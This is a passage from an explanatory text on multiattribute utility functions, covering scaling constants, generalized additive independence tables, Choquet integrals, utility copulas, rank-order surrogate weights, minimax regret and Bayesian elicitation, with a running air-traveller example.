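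The constants then summed to 4.505, far more than the 1 that an additive function requires. With ten constants, a sum that large puts k within about 0.003 of its lower limit of −1. Good levels of different attributes were therefore close substitutes. Improving the retirement plan from worst to best raised utility by 0.44 when everything else was at its worst, but by only about 0.15 once retained earnings were at their best. The planning committee explained that a company with high earnings can pay to improve almost everything else.

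The estimated size of the interaction depended on that one difficult question. To fit an additive function, Nair would have had to answer about 15 per cent instead of 67. People often ask for odds that are too good, which would push the constants up and make k look more negative than it is. But the gap between 15 and 67 per cent is larger than the average gaps in Wakker and Deneffe's experiment, and the committee's explanation makes sense, so the attributes probably did interact. The strength of the interaction is still much less certain than the ratios between the constants.

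His answer also depended on the period the attributes covered. He said 75 per cent when they described a single year and 67 per cent when they described averages over three years. The company could spend high earnings on fixing its other problems the next year, but waiting three years to do so would be worse.

Keeney describes only two of the ten curves in detail. If the others also took three to five answers each, the whole function took about 40 to 60 answers, in addition to the independence checks. Each answer was a point of indifference, which could take several attempts to find. Nair then repeated the process with the other committee members, which led to minor changes. The company used the function to guide discussion, not to make decisions. Keeney also assessed a function with eleven attributes, including deaths, pollution and radioactive waste, in *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*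 (1975). A multilinear function with that many attributes would have 2,047 scaling constants.

### Redefining the attributes

When an independence check fails, the analyst can sometimes change the attributes instead of the formula. Woodward-Clyde's committee cut its list from twelve attributes to ten this way. It dropped the company's ability to attract investment from shareholders, because retained earnings and pay already covered it, and merged two attributes of the retirement plan that served the same purpose. Base pay and incentive pay still overlapped slightly, but after much checking Keeney and Nair accepted independence as a reasonable approximation.

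For base pay, they used a single attribute for the whole staff rather than three. Keeney says that committee members could keep fairness in mind when they judged it. This works when people who know the company interpret the attribute, but a program would receive only the average rise. It would give the same score to a fair distribution and to one that gave everything to the senior principals. Alternatively, a separate function could have combined the three groups' pay into one attribute of the main function. Keeney and Sicherman call this nesting, and suggest it for a study of Mexico City's airports, where capacity had to cover 1975, 1985 and 1995. A nested multiplicative function adds one scaling constant and allows some trade-offs to depend on a third attribute.

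Redefining attributes can also remove an interaction without hiding anything that matters. The traveller with a meeting to attend could replace duration and delay with a single attribute, arrival time, if an hour of delay bothers her no more than an hour of scheduled flying. Her utility for arrival time would drop sharply twelve and a half hours after departure. The two original attributes interacted only because together they determined whether she arrived in time.

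Somebody must still be able to forecast the new attributes. An airline's records list scheduled durations and delays separately, so the traveller's colleague would have to combine them into a probability for each arrival time before he could score a flight. He would also have to redo the curve whenever the meeting moved.

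## Can a utility function allow some interactions without needing too many parameters?

It can if most attributes don't interact, because an analyst then needs parameters only for the combinations that do. The traveller who values comfort on long flights has only one interaction, between class and duration, but the multilinear form needs a constant for every possible interaction. In 1967 Peter Fishburn described a condition under which utility is a sum of terms over small, possibly overlapping groups of attributes. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) gave the condition its current name, generalized additive independence (GAI).

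### Grouping the attributes that interact

Suppose the traveller also minds connections less in business class, because her ticket lets her wait in a lounge. Delay bothers her equally on every flight. Her utility function is then

u = f(duration, class) + g(class, connections) + h(delay),

where each function is a table with one number for every combination of levels in its group.

For this form to fit, she must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probability to every combination within each group. Here are two coin tosses between business-class flights that arrive on time:

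- Toss 1: eight hours non-stop, or sixteen hours with two connections.
- Toss 2: eight hours with two connections, or sixteen hours non-stop.

Both lotteries give the traveller an even chance of eight or sixteen hours in business class, and an even chance of a non-stop flight or two connections in business class. They differ only in which duration comes with which number of connections, which shouldn't matter to her because duration and connections don't share a group. Additive independence would also require her to be indifferent about whether business class comes with the long flight or the short one, and she isn't.

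The three tables have 15 + 9 + 5 = 29 entries, but only 23 free parameters. Both f and g depend on class, so for each of the three classes we can add a number to f and subtract it from g without changing any flight's utility. We can also move a constant between h and the other tables. That makes four entries redundant, and choosing the utility scale's zero and unit removes two more.

The multilinear form needs 22 parameters for the same flights, so GAI saves nothing with four attributes, but it does save parameters when there are more. In the table below, every attribute has five levels and the groups form a chain. With groups of three, for example, the first group contains attributes 1, 2 and 3, the second contains 2, 3 and 4, and so on.

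| Attributes per group | Parameters for 10 attributes | Parameters for 20 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 39 | 79 |
| 2 | 183 | 383 |
| 3 | 823 | 1,823 |
| 4 | 3,623 | 8,623 |
| 5 | 15,623 | 40,623 |

In a chain of groups, doubling the number of attributes multiplies the number of parameters by two to three, while adding one attribute to each group multiplies it by more than four. The multilinear form needs 1,052 parameters for ten attributes and 1,048,634 for twenty. It therefore needs fewer parameters than a chain of large groups for ten attributes, but far more for twenty.

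GAI allows any pattern of preferences over the attributes within a group. In *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, Gonzales and Perny (2004) describe a diner who prefers lamb to vegetables with red wine, is indifferent between them with white, and likes beef least with either wine. No multilinear function can reproduce her full ranking of the six meals, but a table with six entries can. A table for duration and delay would also exactly represent the preferences of the traveller whose meeting starts twelve and a half hours after departure, which the multilinear form could not.

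GAI is a poor choice when every attribute interacts a little with every other. In the function that Keeney built for Woodward-Clyde, good levels of all ten attributes partly substituted for each other. A multiplicative function can represent this with ten free scaling constants because it assumes one fixed pattern of interaction. A GAI function would have to put all ten attributes in a single group, which takes as many parameters as the full table.

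### Numbers that can move between tables

The redundant entries cause trouble for anyone who tunes the tables by hand. The next table shows the entries for the best and worst levels in two versions of the traveller's function. Version B subtracts 0.45 from every business-class entry of f and adds 0.45 to the matching entries of g.

| Entry | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| f: 16 hours, economy | 0 | 0 |
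| f: 16 hours, business | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| f: 8 hours, economy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| f: 8 hours, business | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| g: economy, two connections | 0 | 0 |
| g: economy, non-stop | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| g: business, two connections | 0 | 0.45 |
| g: business, non-stop | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Every flight has the same utility in both versions. A sixteen-hour non-stop flight in business class gets 0.55 in each, from 0.35 + 0.20 in version A and −0.10 + 0.65 in version B. But someone who looked only at f in version B would conclude that the traveller prefers economy. Braziunas and Boutilier say that utility can "flow" between groups through the attributes they share.

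If her colleague adds 0.15 to the entry for sixteen hours in business class, the utility of all such flights rises by 0.15 in either version. But a person tuning by hand usually asks what a number ought to be. If he decides that this entry ought to be 0.50, he raises the utility of those flights by 0.15 in version A and by 0.60 in version B. His judgement about the entry can't be right or wrong until he knows how the tables divide the value of class.

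One remedy is to fix a convention, as in version A, where each entry of f is the utility of an actual flight with connections and delay at their worst. Each entry of g is the utility that fewer connections add in a given class, so a non-stop flight adds 0.30 in economy and 0.20 in business. Fishburn's work gives a general rule of this kind, which Braziunas and Boutilier call the canonical form.

Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, object that the tables in this form can still be misleading. In version A, the non-stop entry of g falls from 0.30 to 0.20 when class improves, although the traveller always prefers a better class. The canonical form also depends on the order in which the analyst takes the groups. They prove that if no group has more than two attributes, and the preference order of each attribute's levels never depends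 on the other attributes, there is a version in which no entry is negative and no table's value falls when an attribute improves. For the eight entries above, we can get such a version by moving between 0.10 and 0.15 of business class's value from f to g. Any amount in that range works, so the result still isn't unique.

The theorem also makes the function easier to fit. A program that fits a utility function usually has to ensure that no improvement lowers the total. With ten attributes of five levels each, this requires 78,125,000 inequalities, one for each single-step improvement. If the program can check each table separately, it needs only 1,840, even when all 45 pairs have tables.

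### Asking about one group at a time

An analyst can avoid the problem of meaning by asking about flights instead of table entries. To learn about duration and class, he might offer the traveller a choice between sixteen hours in business class and a gamble that gives her either eight hours in business class or sixteen in economy. If all the flights have two connections, she is indifferent when the gamble gives her a 64 per cent chance (0.35/0.55) of the better flight. If they are all non-stop, she is indifferent at 56 per cent. Her answer depends on the number of connections because it interacts with class, so the question has no single answer unless the analyst specifies that number.

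Gonzales and Perny give a similar example, in which the right answer is 50.5, 46.7 or 51.9 per cent depending on an attribute that the question doesn't mention, so they describe every outcome in full. Braziunas and Boutilier prove that the analyst has to fix only the attributes that share a group with one of those in the question. In the flight example, he has to fix connections, which share a group with class, but can leave out delay as long as it is the same for every flight.

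The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a reference level for every attribute, such as the worst.
2. For each group, hold the linked attributes at their reference levels, and use standard gambles to place each combination between the group's best and worst.
3. To put the groups on a common scale, find the utilities of two complete outcomes per group, one with the group at its best and one with it at its worst, and all the other attributes at their reference levels.

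With the worst flight as the reference, the lower of the two outcomes is always that flight, which scores 0. Only three complete flights remain:

- eight hours in business class, with two connections and a four-hour delay: 0.55
- non-stop in business class, taking sixteen hours and arriving four hours late: 0.55
- on time in economy, with two connections and sixteen hours: 0.25

The analyst finds the utility of the best flight by adding these and subtracting 0.35, the value of business class when everything else is at its worst, because the first two flights both include it. The total is 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.25 − 0.35 = 1, as it should be.

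The three groups need 13, 7 and 3 local answers. Adding the three complete flights makes 26 answers for 23 parameters, which leaves three to check consistency. At seven yes-or-no questions each, the 23 parameters take 161 questions. That is six sittings, compared with three sittings for the additive function and 53 for the full table.

In their car-rental experiment, Braziunas and Boutilier used local questions of this kind and divided the attributes into 13 groups. They assumed that the utilities of the complete outcomes were already known, so the program had to learn only the local values. They simulated 30 customers for each of three assumptions about what customers typically want. Before any questions, the recommended car's utility was about 13 per cent below the best car's when the program assumed nothing about typical preferences, and just over 2 per cent below when it started with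 an informative guess. Asking 50 well-chosen questions at least halved this shortfall, but asking 100 random ones removed at most a fifth of it.

A follow-up, *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2007), dropped the assumption about complete outcomes. This time the measure was the most a customer could lose by accepting the recommendation, given the answers so far. Averaged over 20 simulated customers, this possible loss fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even with some strategies that used only local questions. It reached zero only with strategies that also used questions about complete outcomes. The same methods quickly reduced the possible loss in a catalogue of 186 apartments, described by eight attributes and 156 parameters.

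The simulated customers always answered correctly, and their preferences had the grouping that the program assumed. These experiments therefore show how few questions a program needs when the model is right, but not whether people can answer those questions reliably. To answer, a person has to imagine a gamble over up to five attributes while keeping several others fixed.

Gonzales and Perny organise their questions by drawing a network that links groups with shared attributes. They begin with a group that has only one neighbour, such as duration and class. Holding class at economy, they find the value of each duration, then repeat this for the other classes. Once the group's table is complete, they remove the group from the network and move to the next. Each gamble describes whole flights, but most details are the same in every option, so the extra text may be less of a burden than it looks.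 Neither pair of researchers compared the two kinds of question on real people.

The network method works best when the groups don't form a loop. If four attributes interact in the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, Gonzales and Perny merge them into two groups of three. With five levels per attribute, merging raises the number of free parameters from 79 to 223. The analyst can calculate the additional values from earlier answers, but has to work out which ones.

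### Choquet integrals limited to pairs

Another way to limit interactions is to give every pair of attributes a single number instead of a table. The Choquet integral, a formula that combines the scores on separate attributes, makes this possible. It has a constant for every set of attributes, as the multilinear form does, but multiplies each constant by the lowest score in the set instead of by the product of the scores. The constants sum to 1, so 2ⁿ − 2 of them are free.

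Grabisch's simplification is to set the constants to zero for all sets with more than k attributes. With k = 2, the formula becomes

u = Σ mᵢuᵢ + Σ mᵢⱼ min(uᵢ, uⱼ).

A utility function that allows only pairwise interactions has n constants for single attributes and n(n − 1)/2 for pairs. Since they sum to 1, the number of free constants is n(n + 1)/2 − 1. Ten attributes require 54 free constants, compared with 1,022 when all interactions are allowed, and twenty require 209, compared with 1,048,574. These counts exclude the points on the single-attribute functions.

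Grabisch and Labreuche give the example of a school that cares about science. If a student is weak in mathematics, the school pays more attention to physics, but if the student is good at mathematics, it pays more attention to languages. It therefore ranks A above B, but D above C:

| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Languages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90 | 60 | 73 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
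| C | 80 | 90 | 60 | 77 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 90 | 82 |

No additive function can produce this ranking, because A and B have the same mark in mathematics, and so do C and D. The scores in the last column come from a Choquet integral with invented constants:

0.5 × mathematics + 0.5 × physics + 0.4 × languages − 0.4 × min(mathematics, physics).

In effect, the better science mark counts for 0.5, the worse one for 0.1 and languages for 0.4. These constants are easier to interpret than the entries of a GAI table, but the school can't set them independently. If it changed −0.4 to −0.6 to reduce the overlap between the sciences, improving the weaker science mark would lower the student's score.

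The Choquet integral assumes that scores on different attributes are comparable, since it has to find the lower one. Marks out of 100 may be comparable. For the traveller, someone would have to decide whether premium economy should score higher on class than a one-hour delay does on punctuality, which isn't necessary with the additive form or GAI. The Choquet integral is also more sensitive to the range of each attribute. If the analyst adds a longer flight to the list and rescales duration, he can correct an additive function by changing its weights. In a Choquet integral, rescaling can change which score is lower, and changing the constants can't fully undo that.

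Limiting the formula to pairs also rules out interactions that appear only when three attributes combine. Even for two attributes, the interaction must depend on the lower score. Because raising a score never makes an option worse, the formula can't represent someone who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish.

### Attribute dominance and utility copulas

Abbas describes a shortcut for cases where one terrible attribute ruins the whole outcome. Under attribute dominance, an outcome has a utility of zero whenever any attribute is at its worst level. In his example, a cancer patient choosing between chemotherapy and radiotherapy cares about quality of life and about how much money she can spend. If either is at its minimum, nothing is worse. Her utility is then a product:

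u(money, health) = u(money, with perfect health) × u(health, given that amount of money).

Spending ranges from nothing to a million dollars, and her utility rises in proportion to it when she has perfect health. Her curve for quality of life bends more when she has less money. With half a million dollars and a quality of life halfway up the scale, her utility is 0.326. An analyst who ignored this dependence and multiplied the two curves, each measured with the other attribute at its best level, would get 0.297.

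Under dominance, any outcome with an attribute at its worst level has a utility of zero, so nobody has to assess it. If dominance held for all four of the traveller's attributes, it would reduce her 223 utilities to 63. Ten attributes with five levels each would still require 1,048,575 utilities, so the analyst also needs some form of independence. Dominance suits attributes whose worst level is something like death, but it is wrong for the traveller, because every economy flight would score zero, however short and punctual.

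A utility copula doesn't require dominance. Abbas uses it to join single-attribute utility functions into a joint one, as a copula in statistics joins separate probability distributions. In one version, the analyst assesses a utility curve for each attribute with all the others at their best, along with the utility of each outcome that has one attribute at its worst and the rest at their best. A formula then gives the utilities of the remaining outcomes. The analyst chooses a function within this formula, often with one adjustable number, δ, that controls how the attributes interact.

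With one such number, δ, ten attributes of five levels each need 41 parameters: 30 points on curves, ten utilities and δ. That is one more than the multiplicative form, which is a special case. In Abbas's two-attribute example, the outcomes with one attribute at its best and the other at its worst have utilities of 0.4 and 0.2. For an outcome halfway up both curves, the multiplicative form gives a utility of 0.40. The copula gives about 0.42 with δ = 1, the value Abbas uses, and about 0.44 with δ = 5.

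Those differences are small, but Abbas reports a sensitivity analysis in which about 25 per cent of decisions could be wrong if an analyst used the multiplicative form when the copula was correct, compared with half if the analyst tossed a coin. The figure doesn't measure how much utility the wrong decisions lose, and many may have been close calls. It also applies only to people whose preferences follow this type of copula, and nobody knows how common they are.

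The copula saves parameters by using a single function to describe how all the attributes interact. The traveller's class interacts with duration and connections but not with delay, and one δ can't express that. Abbas suggests choosing δ either by assessing extra outcomes or by changing it until the function matches the person's trade-offs. The second method is hand-tuning, though of only one number. With two attributes, the version described here only works if the utilities of the two mixed outcomes sum to less than 1. When the sum is higher, Abbas recommends a different version, whose curves are assessed with the other attributes at their worst.

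### Finding the groups

All the GAI methods described so far assume that somebody already knows which attributes belong together. Bacchus and Grove show how to work this out one pair at a time. The analyst holds all but two attributes fixed and asks whether the traveller cares how a coin toss pairs the levels of those two. If she does, he draws a line between the two attributes. Once he has checked every pair, he groups attributes that are all connected to each other, making each group as large as possible. For the traveller, he would draw lines from class to duration and from class to connections, which gives the three groups used above.

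Four attributes form six pairs and ten form 45, but checking even one pair thoroughly takes many comparisons. Ruling out every interaction between the levels of duration and connections takes eight. The analyst would have to repeat these for all 15 combinations of class and delay, for a total of 120. In practice he would ask for only a few of these and rely on the traveller's understanding of her own reasons.

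The drawing can also suggest groups that are too large. Suppose connections tire her more on long journeys, so that duration and connections interact as well. Class, duration and connections are now all linked in the drawing, so the method puts them in one group with 45 entries, and the function has 47 free parameters. If the three attributes interact only in pairs, three smaller tables would be enough, and the total would be 31. Bacchus and Grove point out that checks on pairs can't show whether the smaller tables are enough. A direct test of the GAI condition could, but they think it's probably unreasonable to expect anyone to discover a grouping that way.

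More recent work tries to learn the groups from data. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012), in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, study this only for rankings. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, learn the groups and their utility functions together. Their method uses an ANOVA decomposition, which splits a function into an overall average, the effect of each attribute alone, the extra effect of each pair, and so on. In the standard version, each effect averages to zero across the levels of any attribute it involves, so numbers can't move between terms as they can between GAI tables. The method looks for a decomposition in which most terms are zero, and the remaining terms show which attributes interact. It handles continuous and discrete attributes, and the researchers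 report that it was efficient in numerical tests. The same three researchers apply a similar idea in *Online Learning of Capacity-Based Preference Models* (2024) to models with a constant for every set of attributes, such as the Choquet integral.

Learning the groups this way avoids searching through them one by one. With ten attributes, there are about 35 trillion ways to choose which pairs interact. But the data must contain the right comparisons. If the traveller has always flown business class on long flights and economy on short ones, we can't tell from her past flights whether class matters more to her on long flights.

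The analyst wastes effort if he includes a pair of attributes that don't interact, but he risks wrong choices if he leaves out a pair that do. An unnecessary table for duration and connections would add eight parameters, or 56 yes-or-no questions. If he instead missed the interaction between class and duration, his function would fail in the same way as an additive one. Whatever numbers he put in the remaining tables, it would choose wrongly between business class with two connections and economy non-stop, either for sixteen hours or for eight. The traveller would lose 0.05 in utility from the wrong choice at sixteen hours, or 0.15 at eight.

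## Can a good decision be made without knowing all the parameters?

A decision maker can often choose well without knowing all the parameters, because she needs to know only enough to tell the best option from the rest. The traveller would choose ticket A over ticket B whether duration had a weight of 0.30 or 0.35, so she doesn't have to settle which is right. The simplest way to reduce her work is to ask her only to rank the weights.

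### Asking only for the order

*SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) introduced one such method, SMARTER. The traveller scores the flights on each attribute as before. Then, as in swing weighting, she ranks the attributes by how much she values going from the worst level to the best on each, but she never has to say how much more one improvement is worth than another.

Suppose her order is duration, connections, delay, class. (Her table gives connections and delay the same weight, so she could put either of them second.) The weights can then be any four numbers that sum to 1 and never increase along that order. These sets of weights form a region with four corners:

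- all the weight on duration: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- half each on duration and connections: (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0)
- a third each on everything but class: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0)
- a quarter each: (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4)

If every set of weights in the region is equally likely, the average set is the average of the four corners:

- duration: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.521
- connections: (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.271
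- delay: (1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.146
- class: (1/4) / 4 = 0.063

These are called rank-order centroid weights, because the centroid of a region is its average point. With n attributes, the weight of the one in position i is

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n).

With these weights, ticket A scores 0.79 and ticket B scores 0.60, so she would buy A. She would also buy A with the weights in her table, although A leads by only 0.02 there.

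Edwards and Barron argue for such a crude method because easier questions get more reliable answers, which can make up for the lost detail. Researchers usually test the method by simulation. They generate random options and "true" weights, give the method only the order of those weights, and count how often it still picks the best option. In *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, an early comparison of three formulas, the centroid weights were the most accurate.

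Goodwin (2019), in *Supporting multiattribute decisions in scenario planning using a simple method*, simulated 250,000 decisions with 3 to 15 attributes and 5 to 25 options. He was mainly testing an even cruder method, in which people rank the options on each attribute instead of scoring them. This method typically picked the best option about 75 per cent of the time. When it didn't, it usually picked one nearly as good, so the average loss was about 2 to 4 per cent of the difference in utility between the best option and the worst. SMARTER tended to do better on small problems but had no advantage on the largest.

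Ranking the options as well as the weights can give badly wrong results when the options' values are unevenly spaced. In one of Goodwin's examples, six strategies would earn $0, $50 million, $75 million, $90 million, $99 million and $100 million. With ranks, the last step of $1 million counts as much as the first step of $50 million. He suggests using ordinary scores for any attribute where this matters.

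### Which formula fits real people

The results of these simulations depend on how the researchers generate the true weights. If they draw the weights evenly from all the sets that sum to 1, the centroid weights have an advantage, because they are the average of those sets. Drawing them this way might suit a person who divides 100 points among the attributes. But if she gives the top attribute 100 points and rates each of the others separately, her weights will usually be more even. Goodwin assumed that people rate attributes in this second way, which favours a simpler formula called rank-sum. It gives four attributes 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and divides each by the total.

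| Formula | Weight ranked 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.436 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 0.109 |
| Rank-sum | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Equal ratio (0.716) | 0.385 | 0.276 | 0.198 | 0.141 |
| The traveller's table | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.200 |

The sum-reciprocal formula adds two parts, one that falls in even steps and one that falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. In the equal-ratio formula, each weight is 0.716 times the one before it.

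*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights elicited from real people. The sum-reciprocal weights came closest on average, and the equal-ratio weights did as well on three of the four measures. The centroid weights did relatively poorly, despite doing well in simulations. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, notes that centroid weights favour the top attribute. A newer simulation study, *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (2025), also found the sum-reciprocal formula more robust. An analyst who knows only the order of the attributes should therefore probably use sum-reciprocal weights, although elicited weights are an uncertain standard because they depend so much on how people are asked.

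It may still be worth asking people for more than a ranking of attributes by importance. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) simulated people whose judgements contained random errors. Weights based on stated ratios led to better decisions than weights based on ranks when the errors were small or moderate, and to equally good ones when the errors were large. Both did much better than equal weights. The study assumed that the errors had no consistent direction, which favours ratios, because people who judge importance directly tend to neglect how widely the options vary on each attribute.

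### Keeping every set of weights that fits

A formula reduces the region of possible weights to a single point, so it can't show whether the traveller's order is enough to determine the choice. An analyst can find out by considering the whole region. The difference between two tickets' scores is a weighted sum, so its highest and lowest values in the region occur at corners, and the analyst has to check only the four sets of weights there.

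Suppose there is also a ticket C, a business-class flight with two connections that takes fourteen hours and always arrives on time.

| Weights | A's score minus B's | A's score minus C's |
|---|---|---|
| All on duration | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Half each on duration and connections | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| A third each on all but class | 0.167 | 0.433 |
| A quarter each | −0.025 | 0.075 |

Ticket C beats A on class and delay, so the attribute scores alone don't rule it out. But A has the higher total at all four corners, and therefore for every set of weights that follows her order. The analyst can drop C without learning anything more about her weights.

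He can't drop B in the same way, because B wins when the weights are nearly equal. Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, describe a looser rule with a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.03, A eliminates B, because B can never win by more than 0.03 and A can. When there are more options, this rule can leave nothing to choose, because A can eliminate B, B can eliminate C and C can eliminate A.

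Each further preference the traveller states cuts the region of possible weights again, and one that contradicts her earlier answers leaves no weights at all. For example, if she looks at the tickets and says she prefers C to A, no weights in her order agree with that. She has then misjudged the order, one of the scores or the tickets, or she has preferences that the additive form can't represent. The empty region doesn't show which, so the analyst has to go back over the answers with her.

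In *Simplified Assessment of Single and Multi-Attribute Utility Functions* (1985), Klein, Moskowitz and colleagues propose accepting contradictory answers and letting a computer find the constants that conflict with them least. This always gives a result and saves the traveller from reconsidering their answers, but it also hides the possibility that the form of the function is wrong.

### Unknown constants in a multilinear function

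The same approach works when attributes interact. In *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, Ha and Haddawy apply it to the multilinear form, which has a constant for every combination of attributes. They assume that the analyst already has the single-attribute functions but none of the constants. If a person prefers lottery p to lottery q, then

Σ k_Y × (average of t_Y under p − average of t_Y under q) > 0.

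Here Y is a combination of attributes, k_Y is its constant, and t_Y is the product of the scores on those attributes. The analyst can calculate these products from the scores, so only the constants are unknown. Each constant enters the inequality multiplied by a known number, as the weights do in an additive function.

In their example, there are three attributes with two levels each. For the traveller, these could be whether a flight is on time (1), in business class (2) and non-stop (3). There are seven constants. Utility independence already limits them, because an improvement in one attribute can never make a flight worse. For punctuality, this means that

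- k₁ > 0
- k₁ + k₁₂ > 0
- k₁ + k₁₃ > 0
- k₁ + k₁₂ + k₁₃ + k₁₂₃ > 0.

The other two attributes bring the total to twelve inequalities. Now suppose she says she would rather be on time in economy than late in business class, whether or not the flight is non-stop. That adds k₁ > k₂ and k₁ + k₁₃ > k₂ + k₂₃.

From these fourteen inequalities, a program can deduce that she prefers a punctual, non-stop economy flight to the following gamble:

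- a 50 per cent chance of a late, non-stop flight in business class
- a 30 per cent chance of a punctual economy flight with connections
- a 20 per cent chance of a late business-class flight with connections.

We can see the answer here without a program, because she prefers the sure flight to each of the gamble's three results. A program is useful when some results are better than the sure flight and others are worse.

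Their method quickly becomes impractical as attributes are added, because it starts by finding every edge of the region of possible constants. The time this takes can grow as the number of inequalities raised to a power, which is 3 for three attributes, 7 for four and 127 for eight. A program can avoid most of this work by using linear programming to find the constants that most favour one option over another. With ten attributes, the linear program would have 1,023 unknowns and 5,120 inequalities from utility independence, which an ordinary computer can handle.

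The larger problem is getting enough answers, because with so many unknowns, a few comparisons between particular flights rule out very little. Ha and Haddawy expect that useful conclusions could require an inordinate number of them. They suggest asking for general statements instead, like the traveller's remark about punctuality and class. With ten two-level attributes, a preference about two of them that holds whatever the other eight are gives 256 inequalities. Such a statement is more likely to have exceptions, though, and a single exception makes some of those inequalities false.

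### Choosing the option with the smallest possible loss

When several options survive, the analyst can choose between them by minimax regret, which picks the option whose greatest possible loss is smallest. Braziunas and Boutilier illustrate it with two flights. Flight A is worth between $800 and $1,000 to a traveller, and flight B between $980 and $1,200. If she chooses B, she loses at most $20, which happens if B is worth $980 and A is worth $1,000. If she chooses A, she could lose as much as $400, which happens if A is worth $800 and B is worth $1,200. Minimax regret therefore recommends B.

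For every pair of options x and y, a program finds the parameters that give y the biggest advantage over x. The largest of these advantages across all alternatives y is the maximum regret of x. The program then recommends the option with the lowest maximum regret.

The table of corners shows that ticket A can lose to ticket B by at most 0.025, and B to A by at most 0.300, so the rule picks A. The rule also gives the traveller a guaranteed limit on how much she could lose by her choice, which the centroid weights don't.

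If a possible loss of 0.025 is too much, the analyst can ask another question to test whether all four weights are equal, which is the worst case for A. He could ask whether she would rather fly ten hours in economy or sixteen in business class, with the same connections and delay. If she chooses the ten-hour flight, the weight of class must be less than 0.8 times the weight of duration. That rules out equal weights, and the most she can lose with A falls to 0.006. If she chooses business class, he should recommend B, because she could still lose 0.025 with A but at most 0.011 with B.

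### How many questions it takes

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, turned this into a procedure for much larger problems. Their program uses a generalized additive function, in which utility is a sum of small tables, and keeps a lower and an upper bound for every entry. It then repeats four steps:

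1. Find the option with the lowest maximum regret.
2. Stop if that regret is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, find the rival that could beat the recommended option by the most. Among the table entries that describe either option, pick the one with the widest bounds, and ask whether its value is above the midpoint.
4. Adjust the bound and start again.

In step 3, a person would answer a standard gamble question with a fixed probability. The greatest possible loss usually falls if the answer raises the lower bound on the recommended option or lowers the upper bound on its rival. Any other answer may leave it unchanged.

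The researchers tested the procedure on 45 simulated customers for each problem. In the car-rental problem, the greatest possible loss fell from about 18 per cent of the best car's utility to below 2 per cent after 80 questions, and almost to zero after 160. The paper gives the number of parameters as 435 in one place and 150 in another. In a problem about choosing a house, with nearly 48 million possible descriptions, the greatest possible loss fell from 40 per cent to under 5 per cent in about 120 questions.

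They compared this with a strategy that always asks about the parameter with the widest bounds, whether or not it affects the recommendation. That strategy has only a weak mathematical guarantee. It needs about 3.2 questions per parameter to guarantee a ninefold reduction in total uncertainty, such as from 18 per cent to 2. It did poorly in the car-rental simulations because it asked about combinations that no company offers, such as a luxury saloon with a four-cylinder engine.

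Shi and Knox's 2026 method, which rules out half of the remaining sets of weights with each comparison, also does not depend on which options are available. That makes sense for a reward function, which has to work in situations nobody has listed. For a single choice from a known list, many of the comparisons could be wasted, because they separate sets of weights that lead to the same choice.

The easiest question to answer is a direct choice between two options. Boutilier and colleagues suggest asking the customer to compare the recommended option with the alternative that could beat it by the most, but they didn't test this. Braziunas and Boutilier later tested simpler comparisons, between combinations of levels within one table. In their simulations, these comparisons reduced the possible loss quickly for about the first ten questions. After that, gambles worked better, because they show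 how far apart two combinations are as well as which one is preferable. A program could therefore start with comparisons and use gambles only if it needs more precision.

At 30 answers per sitting, a customer would still need three sittings to answer 80 questions. That is too long for renting a car but reasonable for a high-stakes decision. The simulated customers also never made a mistake, so real people might need more questions or end up with a worse choice.

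### Using probabilities instead of bounds

Minimax regret gives an unlikely combination of parameters as much weight as a likely one. The Bayesian alternative is to assign each possible combination a probability and recommend the option with the highest expected utility.

In the example of the two flights, suppose that every value within each range is equally likely and the two values are independent. Flight B is then worth $190 more than flight A on average, and there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that A is worth more. The average loss from choosing B is about three cents. The $20 loss used in minimax regret is possible but very unlikely. By the Bayesian calculation, asking any question about these flights is worth at most about three cents.

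Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, use this kind of calculation to choose questions. They begin with a probability distribution over utility functions, which they suggest learning from similar people. For each possible question, their program works out how much the answer would improve the decision on average:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (expected utility of the best option after that answer) − (expected utility of the best option now).

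The method asks the question with the highest value, updates the probabilities, and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from its recommendation falls below a threshold.

For example, suppose one flight is worth exactly $1,000 to the traveller, and another is equally likely to be worth anything from $800 to $1,300. The second is worth $1,050 on average, so without any questions she should choose it. The program could ask whether it is worth more than $1,000. There is a 60 per cent chance that she says yes, and its average value is then $1,150. If she says no, she takes the first flight and gets $1,000. The average result is

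0.6 × $1,150 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $1,090,

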